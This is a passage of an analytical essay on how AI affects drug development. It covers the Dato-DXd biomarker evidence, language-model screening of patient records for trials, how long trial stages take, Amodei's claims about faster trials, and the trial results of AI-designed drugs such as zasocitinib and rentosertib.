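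| Nonsquamous | 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.63 (0.51–0.79) |
| Squamous | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.41 (0.95–2.08) |
| Biomarker-positive | 6.9 | 4.1 | 0.57 (0.41–0.79) |
| Biomarker-negative | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.16 (0.79–1.70) |

The biomarker results cover only the 350 or so patients with a usable tumour sample. Among patients who tested positive for the biomarker, tumours shrank substantially in 32.7 percent of those on Dato-DXd and 10.3 percent of those on docetaxel. Among those who tested negative, the figures were 16.9 and 15.1 percent, as OncLive reported. Dato-DXd may have been worse than docetaxel for the negative patients, but the confidence interval for their hazard ratio is wide, so the drug may also have been somewhat better.

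AstraZeneca had planned the comparison of tumour types before the trial, but not the biomarker analysis. Its press release, *Novel Computational Pathology-Based TROP2 Biomarker for Datopotamab Deruxtecan* (2024), calls that analysis exploratory. Fierce Biotech objected that the reasoning was circular, because the company had used the same trial to tune and confirm the biomarker. David Fredrickson, who runs AstraZeneca's cancer business, replied that the company had validated the biomarker on other studies first, but he accepted that it needed more work.

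The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how much the tuning matters. If AstraZeneca had fixed the cut-offs in advance, chance would produce a difference this large between the hazard ratios of positive and negative patients only about 0.6 percent of the time. If the tuning amounted to ten independent attempts, the best of them would show a difference this large by chance about 6 percent of the time. The result is still fairly encouraging, but a regulator would want to see it repeated in new patients.

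On a rough calculation, the biomarker accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in results between the two tumour types. Fierce Biotech suggested that it might explain the difference better than tumour type alone, since 66 percent of nonsquamous tumours were positive, compared with 44 percent of squamous ones. If the biomarker explained the whole difference, mixing positive and negative patients in those proportions should give hazard ratios of about 0.73 for nonsquamous tumours and 0.85 for squamous ones. The trial found 0.63 and 1.41.

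### What later studies found

AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their American application for nonsquamous lung cancer in November 2024 and applied instead for patients with EGFR mutations, for whom the FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2025. In the first follow-up results, the biomarker has not worked so far in these patients. OncLive's *Beyond the Target* (2026) reports that among 68 of them treated with Dato-DXd, the cancer typically worsened after 5.8 months in biomarker-positive patients and 5.7 months in negative ones. With so few patients, a moderate difference is still possible, but nothing in the data suggests one. Alissa Cooper, a lung cancer specialist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, asked in November 2026 what the right biomarker for these patients was: "Is it the EGFR mutation itself?"

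The main test of the biomarker is a phase 3 trial called Avanzar, in patients who have had no earlier treatment for advanced disease and have no targetable mutation. AstraZeneca lists 1,350 participants. Half receive Dato-DXd with the company's immunotherapy durvalumab and chemotherapy, and the others receive a rival immunotherapy, pembrolizumab, with chemotherapy. For this trial, AstraZeneca named biomarker-positive patients as a main group for analysis before seeing the results. The trial also includes biomarker-negative patients. Without them, it could not show whether the drug works just as well in people who lack the biomarker.

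Avanzar's results were due in the second half of 2025, but Oncology Pipeline's *Datroway and Trodelvy's new breast cancer battle* reported early in 2026 that they had been delayed twice, by a year in total. In August, Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca touts Enhertu, Orpathys dual lung cancer wins amid bispecific failure* reported that they were still expected before the end of 2026. The partners nevertheless seem to have gained confidence in the biomarker. In January they added results in patients who test positive for it to the main endpoints of another phase 3 trial, Tropion-Lung07.

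AstraZeneca has had a clearer success with a simpler test. Its drug savolitinib blocks MET, a protein that helps some EGFR-mutated lung cancers resist treatment. Pathologists can judge MET from stained slides and a count of gene copies. After an early look at a phase 2 trial, AstraZeneca and its partner Hutchmed raised the minimum amount of tumour MET required for patients to qualify. In August 2026 AstraZeneca announced that, in a later, separate phase 3 trial, savolitinib combined with osimertinib had delayed the disease and lengthened lives compared with chemotherapy. The success came from choosing a cut-off on one set of patients and testing the drug on another. However sophisticated its software, the Dato-DXd biomarker will need the same kind of evidence.

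### Checking health records against entry criteria

Once a company knows which patients it wants, it has to find them. Suppose the trial of compound 212, the invented kidney drug, admits adults with the disease who have high K1 in their urine, have not had a heart attack in the past six months, and take no medicine that suppresses the immune system. An ordinary database search can check a patient's age, but much of the rest may appear only in doctors' notes, which can run to hundreds of pages for one patient.

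Software built around a language model first splits the trial's criteria into separate questions. For each question, it retrieves the passages most likely to contain the answer. The model reads them, marks the criterion as met, not met or unclear from the patient's file, and copies out the passage it relied on. If a note reads "MI in March, stent placed," the model has to identify MI as a heart attack, work out whether March was more than six months ago, and check that the note is not about the patient's father. Another note might list only prednisone, and the model has to infer that the patient's immune system is suppressed. A member of the trial staff then checks the passages and contacts the patients who seem to qualify. Doctors do not routinely measure K1, so few of these patients will have a result on file, and the company still has to run that test.

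In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Qiao Jin and colleagues, mostly at the US National Institutes of Health, tested a system of this kind called TrialGPT. Doctors reviewed 1,015 of its decisions on single criteria and judged 87.3 percent correct, compared with 88.7 to 90 percent for the doctors' own decisions. In a small test, people who used TrialGPT needed 42.6 percent less time to screen patients. The study used short written summaries of patients, which are far tidier than hospital records. TrialGPT ran on GPT-4, though, and the models of late 2026 are much better.

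A 2025 *JAMA* study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, gives stronger evidence. Ozan Unlu and colleagues used GPT-4 to recruit for a heart failure trial. They took 4,476 patients identified by a simple database search and randomly assigned them to screening by staff alone or by staff with AI. Staff with AI found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, compared with 284 and 19 for staff alone. In earlier work, the same system judged individual eligibility criteria correctly at least 97.9 percent of the time and cost about 11 cents per patient.

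AI nearly doubled enrolment in the study, though the numbers are small. The study also shows the limits of better searching, because in both groups more than nine in ten eligible patients did not enrol. Staff still have to reach people, and people have to agree to take part. Finding someone faster does not make them more likely to join if they live two hours from the hospital and cannot take time off work.

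### AstraZeneca's project with Oracle

On 20 October 2026 AstraZeneca and the American software company Oracle announced a project to search records on a much larger scale. The agreement is non-binding and the companies have not disclosed its financial terms, according to pharmaphorum's *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026). AstraZeneca contributes its knowledge of medicine and regulation, and Oracle contributes its computing systems and health data. The first programme is in Abu Dhabi. The two companies will work there with the local health company M42 to find people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, make sure they receive the recommended care, and recruit more patients for trials. Oracle and M42 had announced in November 2025 that they would build unified patient records across the United Arab Emirates.

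The partners have announced aims but no results. They have not said how many patients they expect to find, how accurate the search is, or how much faster trials will recruit. To show that the project works, they could compare it with ordinary recruitment, as Unlu and colleagues did, and count how many patients found by the software are eligible and join a trial.

High blood pressure is a sensible place to start, because it is common and doctors record it as a number. For the same reason, success in Abu Dhabi would be weak evidence that the system can recruit for a cancer trial, where the criteria may include the exact mutation, every earlier treatment and the reason each one stopped. AstraZeneca's planned projects in cancer and other diseases in the United States, Europe and the Middle East will be harder tests. The Abu Dhabi records may have a big advantage over most American ones, because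 a patient's history should stay together when the patient changes hospital.

### The costs of choosing patients

Testing patients takes time and money. Fredrickson acknowledged that many laboratories lack the slide scanner and software needed to use the Dato-DXd biomarker. AstraZeneca is developing the test with the Swiss company Roche and has begun talking to laboratories about equipment. Scanners must also give consistent results, because the test has a precise cut-off. If 76 percent of a tumour's cells fall below the limit on one scanner and 74 percent on another, the patient tests positive at one hospital and negative at the next. Some patients have too little tumour tissue left to test, and a new lung biopsy can be painful and risky.

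If a drug works in selected patients, regulators usually approve it only for them. AstraZeneca estimates that 10 to 15 percent of Western patients with non-small-cell lung cancer have EGFR mutations, and that about a third of those tumours develop high levels of MET after treatment. The savolitinib combination could therefore help at most 3 to 5 percent of Western patients with this cancer. Restricting Dato-DXd's label to biomarker-positive patients would exclude about a third of patients with nonsquamous tumours. Daina Graybosch, an analyst at the investment bank Leerink Partners, warned in 2024 that Dato-DXd could become irrelevant if its results in selected patients were not clearly better than those of rivals that don't require a biomarker test.

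Sacituzumab tirumotecan, a rival drug that also acts on TROP2, has since set a high standard. OncLive reported that in a 2026 trial, patients who took it with pembrolizumab typically went 15.0 months before their cancer worsened, against 5.7 months for those on chemotherapy and pembrolizumab. The trial selected patients by another protein, PD-L1, rather than by TROP2. The patients were also receiving their first treatment for advanced disease, so the figures are of little use for judging how the drug would compare with Dato-DXd in the TROPION-Lung01 patients.

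Selection also excludes some patients the drug would have helped. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients are positive for the Dato-DXd biomarker. At the response rates in TROPION-Lung01, about 20 of the positive patients and 7 of the 40 negative ones would see their tumours shrink on the drug. A doctor who gave it only to positive patients would miss about a quarter of the responders. The net loss would be smaller, because about 6 of the 40 negative patients would respond to docetaxel instead. But docetaxel caused serious side effects in 42.1 percent of patients in the trial, against 25.6 percent for Dato-DXd, according to the 2025 review *Antibody drugs conjugates in non–small cell lung cancer*.

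When software searches patient records for a trial and staff check only the patients it passes, nobody notices the eligible ones it rejected. Those patients are unlikely to be a random sample. People who rarely see a doctor have little in their records, and when a record shows no evidence of a diagnosis, the software cannot distinguish a healthy person from one who was never tested.

Software can turn such gaps into unequal treatment. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in 2019 for a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used past spending to estimate how ill people were, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A trial that recruits through records with similar gaps may fill faster but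 leave doctors unsure how well the drug works in people the trial left out.

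## Why clinical trials limit the pace

George Yancopoulos of Regeneron made the industry's case by saying that AI will not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, and that it will not turn 15 years into 5, according to 东方财富网. The second claim is easier to check than most in the dispute, because researchers have measured how long each stage of testing takes and how many drugs get through it.

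### How long each stage takes

The lengths in the table are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Average length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55% |
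| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 92% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

If a drug takes 15 years to develop, these figures leave 4.5 years for the work before human trials. Even if AI eliminated that work, the drug would still take 10.5 years. To reduce the total to 5 years, the trials and the review would have to take less than half as long as they do now, so Yancopoulos is right unless trials themselves change.

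Published estimates of how long drug development takes differ mainly because they start and end at different events. The seven years of human testing that Newsroom America quoted is close to the median of 7.2 years in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, which counts from a drug's first trial to the company's application for approval. The health-data company IQVIA (2026), which counts through to approval, puts the median for the whole industry at 10 years in 2025. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, includes the laboratory years and gives a total of 10 to 15, as Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports. In *Timelines of translational science*, the median drug took 8 years from first trial to approval, but 36 years from the start of research on the technology behind it.

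Averages are also higher than medians because a few drugs take extremely long. In the same study, the average time from first trial to approval was 9.4 years. The length of a single trial also varies by disease, averaging 1.1 years for drugs that treat the eyes and ears and 3.9 years for cancer and immune drugs, according to *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies*.

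IQVIA's median development time, counted from a drug's first trial, has not fallen as AI has spread. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives it as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. This is only weak evidence against AI, because a drug that finished in 2025 after 10 years entered its first trial around 2015, before nearly all the software in this dispute existed.

Estimates of the overall success rate also vary. *George's Five Principles for Radical Innovation*, from Yancopoulos's own company, Regeneron, uses 12 percent, almost twice Norstella's figure. The 12 percent figure may be higher partly because it is older, since Norstella finds that the rate has fallen with each new analysis. More than 75 percent of drugs passed phase 1 in 2006–2008, and fewer than 40 percent do now. Some of that decline may be good news, because companies now use biomarkers to see early that a drug is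 not having its intended effect, and they stop before paying for a larger trial.

### Shorter programmes and better odds

In a hypothetical 12-year drug programme, 5 years come before human trials. If AI removed those 5 years entirely, 7 would remain.

If 100 candidates entered trials with the same success rates as in the earlier example (50, 30 and 60 percent in the three phases), 9 would win approval, leaving aside the review, which nearly all drugs pass. If better targets doubled the phase 2 rate to 60 percent, 18 would win approval, even if every trial took as long as before.

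When Pascal Soriot talks about AI at AstraZeneca, he mostly describes the gain in the second example. He says AI helps the company design drugs faster, but the improvement he calls enormous is a higher probability of success in phase 3. Whether that leads to more new drugs depends on how the company achieves it. In the example, 15 candidates reach phase 3 and 6 of them fail. Software that spotted 3 of those 6 in advance would raise the phase 3 success rate from 60 to 75 percent and, at $400 million a trial, save $1.2 billion. The company would still get only 9 new drugs unless it spent the savings on other candidates.

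Better drugs, as opposed to better predictions, can also bring a treatment sooner. Suppose ten companies each test one candidate against the same disease, and the outcomes are independent. If each candidate has a 9 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61 percent. Doubling each candidate's chance to 18 percent raises that to 86 percent, so patients are less likely to wait for another round of trials.

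### What takes the time

Recruitment is the delay AI can most obviously reduce. Median enrolment time was more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA. A year earlier, its research arm, the IQVIA Institute, called enrolment the largest opportunity to shorten trials. If software halved enrolment time in both phase 2 and phase 3, a company would save about 16 months. The saving might shrink once every company had such software, because they would be competing for the same patients.

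After patients enrol, researchers have to wait for the endpoint. In the trial of compound 212, the hypothetical kidney drug, it takes three years for enough patients to reach kidney failure. AI can shorten this wait only by helping researchers find an outcome they can measure sooner.

Companies also lose time between trials, while they analyse results, plan the next study, manufacture more of the drug and consult regulators. These gaps recently grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute. AI can speed up the writing and analysis, and occasionally it makes a study unnecessary. The French drugmaker Sanofi told Reuters that an AI-based approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, which saved at least a year. Potter reports that Soriot wants to halve the time AstraZeneca spends developing manufacturing methods. Much of that work goes on alongside the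 trials, so speeding it up shortens the programme only when patients would otherwise be waiting for the drug.

A company can also merge phases. The American drugmaker Merck began testing its cancer drug pembrolizumab in a small phase 1 trial in 2011. When tumours shrank, Merck kept adding groups of patients to the same trial until there were more than 1,200, and the FDA approved the drug in 2014. This did not require AI, but the drug had to show its effect early enough to justify expanding the trial.

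Detecting rare harms also requires many patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people must take the drug for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Few trials are that large, so regulators accept fewer patients. For long-term medicines that treat diseases that are not life-threatening, international guidelines recommend that companies treat about 1,500 people in all, at least 100 of them for a year. AI can help with the reports that come in after approval. Pfizer already uses it to summarise thousands of safety reports from 140 countries, but this does not make a harm that takes two years to develop appear any sooner.

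Regulatory review is now one of the shorter steps. In 1992 the FDA needed 26.6 months to review a drug, and it now needs 9.9, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). The table's longer figure of 1.3 years probably includes applications that the agency sent back for more work.

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis thinks AI can save up to 2 of the 4 years before human trials. OpenAI cites one analysis in which AI tools cut the time spent in trials by more than 20 percent. Saving 2 years before trials and a fifth of the remaining 8 would shorten a 12-year programme to 8.4 years. That is close to the 8 years Narasimhan hopes to reach within a decade, so his target looks ambitious but plausible. But Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped count the AI-enabled drugs in trials, told Reuters he did not think they would win approval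 any faster, because of bottlenecks in trials and regulation.

### What the FDA has changed

Regulators can remove some delays themselves. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers. It promises companies that receive one a decision one to two months after they complete their application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency gives the vouchers to drugs it thinks serve national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis or bringing manufacturing back to the United States, and it named the first nine drugs that October. Saving ten months is worth a great deal to a company with a drug ready to sell, but it shortens a 12-year programme by about 7 percent and gives reviewers less time to find problems.

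In April 2025 the FDA said it would phase out its animal-testing requirement for antibody drugs and wanted animal studies in general to become the exception within three to five years. Companies can instead offer tests on lab-grown human tissue and computer models of toxicity, which give AI a direct role. Draft guidance in December 2025 proposed shortening or dropping the usual six-month monkey study for many antibodies. These changes may reduce the number of monkeys used more than they shorten development, because companies often run the longest animal studies during early human trials.

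Two senior FDA officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2026 that the agency would by default accept one pivotal trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two trials it had traditionally expected. Companies often run the two trials in parallel, so dropping one will save more money than time, although a company that needs half as many patients should find them sooner.

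The FDA has also begun to accept AI in trials. In December 2025 it qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists assess liver samples in trials for the liver disease MASH. Pathologists often disagree about these samples. More consistent scores would reduce the random variation in the results, so trials would need fewer patients.

None of these changes shortens the wait for an endpoint. Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, wants the United States to go further to speed up the start of trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she recommends Australia's system, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. Trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, according to people in the industry whom she interviewed informally.

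According to 自由時報, Narasimhan said regulators might require less testing in people if AI could predict a drug's effects accurately enough. A company could show such accuracy only by checking the predictions against results in patients, so the early exemptions would probably go to familiar kinds of drugs with many past trials.

### Amodei's argument that better drugs need shorter trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy but largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit, and regulators struggle to decide whether it is worth the harm. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get from start to finish in about a year. AI would work on many drugs at once and need only a few tries for each disease.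 It might also produce cell tests, animal models or simulations that better predict human results, so that fewer trials fail. On those assumptions, he says, medicine could be transformed in 5 to 10 years even with trials.

The statistics support the first part of this argument. In a trial that counts events such as kidney failures, the number it must record is roughly

*d* = 31.4 / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the hazard ratio and 31.4 is the constant from the earlier formula for trial size. The table applies this to the 2,000 patients in the trial of compound 212, assuming that all of them start on the same day and that 5 percent of those on placebo reach kidney failure each year.

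| Failures the drug prevents | Failures the trial must record | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 631 | 8.2 years |
| 30% | 247 | 3 years |
| 50% | 65 | 10 months |
| 90% | 6 | 6 weeks |

A trial of a drug that prevents half the failures reaches its endpoint almost ten times as fast as a trial of one that prevents a fifth. The bottom row of the table is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable for so few events. The table also covers only the wait for the endpoint. Even if a drug prevents 90 percent of failures, the company still has to recruit patients, and regulators will want at least a year of safety data because patients will take the tablets for life. These delays make up more of the total time as the drug gets better.

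Real drugs show a similar pattern. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that cancer drugs developed for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Drugs for selected patients tend to have larger effects in the people who receive them. The lung cancer drug adagrasib, which acts on tumours with one particular mutation, took 2.9 years from its first trial to the application for its approval. The seven years that critics of Amodei quote is therefore a typical figure, and some drugs take less time.

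Covid vaccines are his main example, and they were faster still. The BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen vaccines took eight months, against a median of 7.3 years for the infectious-disease medicines in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. The strong effect helped. In BioNTech and Pfizer's main trial, 162 people on placebo caught Covid, compared with 8 who had received the vaccine. Unusual conditions also helped. The virus was spreading so quickly that a trial of about 43,000 volunteers could collect those cases in under four months. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Amodei's figure of nine months is for emergency authorisation, but the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine did not receive full American approval until August 2021, 16 months after its first trial began.

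Developers settled on the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but human testing took up most of the year. Volunteers received the first doses in March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Amodei thinks two months should have been enough for such vaccines. The two doses were four weeks apart, which would have left about a month to find the right dose and count infections. Some harms took longer to notice. In April 2021 American health authorities recommended pausing the Janssen vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients.

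The other infectious-disease figures fit Amodei's argument less well. Antibiotics often cure infections within days, so medicines for infections should move through trials quickly if weak effects and slow endpoints explain most of the delay. But their median of 7.3 years is about the same as for rare-disease drugs. One reason is that companies usually compare a new antibiotic with an older one that also works, so the difference between them is small even though both are highly effective. Other reasons are unrelated to how well a drug works. The antibiotic oritavancin took more than 18 years, during which its makers changed the manufacturing process several times and an earlier owner withdrew its application.

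In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials would take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo objects that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage development.

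The example shows that reliable success does not guarantee fast trials. It less clearly refutes Amodei, who was talking about large effects. Amgen's osteoporosis drug denosumab had a large effect, reducing new spinal fractures by 68 percent in a trial of about 7,900 women published in 2009. By the formula above, some 24 fractures would have been enough to show that effect, and the trial must have passed that number within the first year. It still ran for three years, because hip fractures, which are rarer and more dangerous, took longer to accumulate, and because doctors wanted to know whether a drug that women might take for many years stayed safe and effective.

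### When an early measurement can replace the outcome

Trials can avoid such waits by using surrogate endpoints. The FDA approved adagrasib because it shrank tumours, without first requiring proof that patients lived longer. Drugs that win this kind of accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner than others, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, although some might have been quick anyway because they were promising.

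A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with placebo. Both suppressed the irregular beats, so a model trained only to predict heartbeats would have recommended them. But 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

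AI can search old trials for measurements that predict outcomes better. Proving that one works is harder because it requires trials that recorded both the measurement and the outcome, preferably for several kinds of drug. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. The data were scattered among companies, few people wanted to pay for work that would benefit all their competitors, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque. These problems held up the effort more than the science did, and better software would have helped very little with them.

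The effort can still benefit a whole field. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA relied on surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. Shorter trials leave a company more years to sell its drug before the patent expires. If AI improves drugs but not endpoints, investment may therefore keep going to diseases whose drugs are already quick to test.

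### Slow diseases and the ten-year deadline

Alzheimer's disease is the hardest case for Amodei's argument. One American trial, A4, tested whether Eli Lilly's antibody solanezumab could slow mental decline in 1,169 people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Participants took the drug or a placebo for about four and a half years. This single attempt at prevention took nine years, from the trial's start in 2014 to the 2023 results showing that the drug had not worked.

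A stronger drug would not necessarily have given a faster answer. If symptoms appear five years after the damage that causes them, even a drug that stops all new damage would not reduce the number of people who develop symptoms in the first five years of a trial. Enrolling more patients would not shorten that wait. Researchers would need a surrogate, an earlier measurement that predicts whether patients will benefit, and amyloid has been a poor one so far. The FDA approved the antibody aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, but its maker, Biogen, never convincingly showed that it helped patients and abandoned it in 2024.

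In his essay, Amodei predicted that fairly simple treatments would eventually prevent Alzheimer's disease, but warned that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". If that is right, people who already have dementia when a preventive drug arrives will still have it afterwards. He did not account for these patients when he said in his investor video that Alzheimer's would be a relic of the past within a decade. He was more cautious on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he said that trials would still take time but that AI could speed them up substantially.

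Karl Lauterbach was one of the doctors who called Amodei's goal impossible. He objected to the ten-year deadline for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). *MIT Technology Review* reached the same conclusion because human testing usually takes seven years.

Slow trials limit progress against some diseases on the list more than others. They strongly limit progress in preventing Alzheimer's disease, unless a drug already in trials works. Researchers began testing two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, in people without symptoms in the early 2020s. Trials are less of a limit for cancer. Adagrasib and pembrolizumab both needed less than four years of trials before approval, though neither cures most of the patients who take it. Trials limit progress least for depression, because they can measure an improvement in symptoms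 within weeks, so slow trials will probably not be the main reason if depression is still common in 2036.

Trial length also determines how many times researchers can learn from failure before the deadline. Amodei allows for a few tries per disease. If a trial programme takes seven years, a candidate that enters phase 1 in 2028 finishes testing in 2035, which is too late to test an improved version by the end of 2036. If a programme takes one year, as Amodei expects, researchers could fail five or six times and still meet the deadline.

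## How AI-discovered drugs have fared in human trials

By early December 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had designed from start to finish. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) put the number at zero in mid-October, and press reports on 5 November gave the same figure. That could change in March 2027, when the agency is due to decide on zasocitinib, a tablet for psoriasis. Even if the agency approves it, people will disagree about whether it is an AI drug, because its designers combined machine learning with older physics-based software and biologists had already found the target.

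### Which drugs count

Two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, designed zasocitinib, which belongs to the Japanese drugmaker Takeda. Schrödinger's software calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to its target from the forces between atoms. These calculations are slow, so chemists use machine learning to extend the results to many more molecules. Zasocitinib targets TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, since 2022. IntuitionLabs, which builds AI software for drug companies, considers rentosertib, not zasocitinib, the most advanced AI drug. AI both picked rentosertib's target and designed the molecule, but the drug has only just entered phase 3.

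Under a looser definition, which includes finding new uses for molecules that chemists designed long before, the first approval of an AI-discovered drug came years ago. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and proposed Eli Lilly's arthritis tablet baricitinib. In the British RECOVERY trial, which included about 8,000 hospital patients, 12 percent of those on baricitinib died, compared with 14 percent of those on usual care alone. The FDA approved baricitinib for Covid-19 in 2022.

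Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, say that perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI is in a phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck. The trial tested the cancer vaccine that Silicon Valley celebrated in August. Software chooses which mutations in each patient's tumour the vaccine should target, and the vaccine, given with pembrolizumab, delayed the return of the cancer. Primack and Rychlewski see this use of AI more as a way to make decisions for individual patients than as a way to develop drugs.

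| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | Covid-19 | A new use for an existing drug | Approved in 2022 |
| Moderna's vaccine | Melanoma | The choice of mutations for each patient | Succeeded in phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Part of the molecule's design | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improvements to an antibody | In phase 3 |
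| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | The target and the molecule | In phase 3 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | A new use for an existing compound | Dropped after phase 2 |

Only the trials of rentosertib test the claim that AI can both find a target and design a drug for it. The other drugs' trials test narrower claims, which are easier to support when the biology is already familiar.

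### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Zasocitinib has the best trial results of any drug that AI helped to design. In a phase 2 trial of 259 patients with psoriasis, a third of those on the highest dose had completely clear skin after 12 weeks, compared with none on placebo. Takeda then ran phase 3 trials with nearly 3,000 patients. One of these, LATITUDE Atlas, compared zasocitinib with an older drug, deucravacitinib. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib.

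Because both drugs block TYK2, the difference must come from the molecules or their doses. Stein Gold, a dermatologist who led the trial, says zasocitinib did better because it is more selective for TYK2 and blocks the immune signal interleukin-23 for longer. Design software can help with both. The trial therefore supports the view that such software can help chemists improve on an existing drug, though it doesn't show how well they would have done without the software.

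The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Patients take the tablet every day, and psoriasis usually returns when treatment stops, so the drug is not a cure.

### Rentosertib for lung scarring

Rentosertib is a tablet for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its maker, Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick an enzyme called TNIK as the target and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. The drug then went through a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

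Insilico Medicine (2026) describes the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

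A difference of 119 millilitres in 12 weeks would be a large benefit in a disease where lung capacity normally only declines. But each group had only about 18 patients. If changes in capacity have a standard deviation of 180 millilitres, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 240. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of the three treatment groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients could keep taking their usual medicines. The mix of those medicines could easily differ between groups this small. The review also mentions rare side effects, including harm to the liver.

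Such results proved misleading for an earlier drug for the same disease. The Belgian company Galapagos tested ziritaxestat in a 12-week trial of 23 patients. Lung capacity rose by 8 millilitres in patients on the drug and fell by 87 millilitres in those on placebo. Galapagos then ran two phase 3 trials in about 1,300 patients. It stopped both in 2021, and the drug had not slowed the loss of lung capacity.

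In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, to the first patient in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The main endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Bristol Myers Squibb's much larger phase 3 trial of admilparant, another drug for the disease, enrolled about 1,255 patients in three equal groups (Johnson 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*).

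The earlier formula for trial size gives an idea of what each trial can detect. Suppose yearly changes in capacity have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres and Insilico splits its patients equally between drug and placebo. Its trial then has a four in five chance of detecting a benefit of 94 millilitres a year, and Bristol Myers Squibb's has the same chance of detecting 58 millilitres. Insilico's 320 patients are enough if the phase 2a benefit is real and lasts, but the trial will probably miss a benefit half that size.

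Insilico and its investigators have emphasised that rentosertib seemed to work better at higher doses in phase 2a. Admilparant's results, announced in October, are also a reason not to read too much into differences between doses. In that much larger trial, 60 milligrams twice a day significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of 120 milligrams was not statistically significant.

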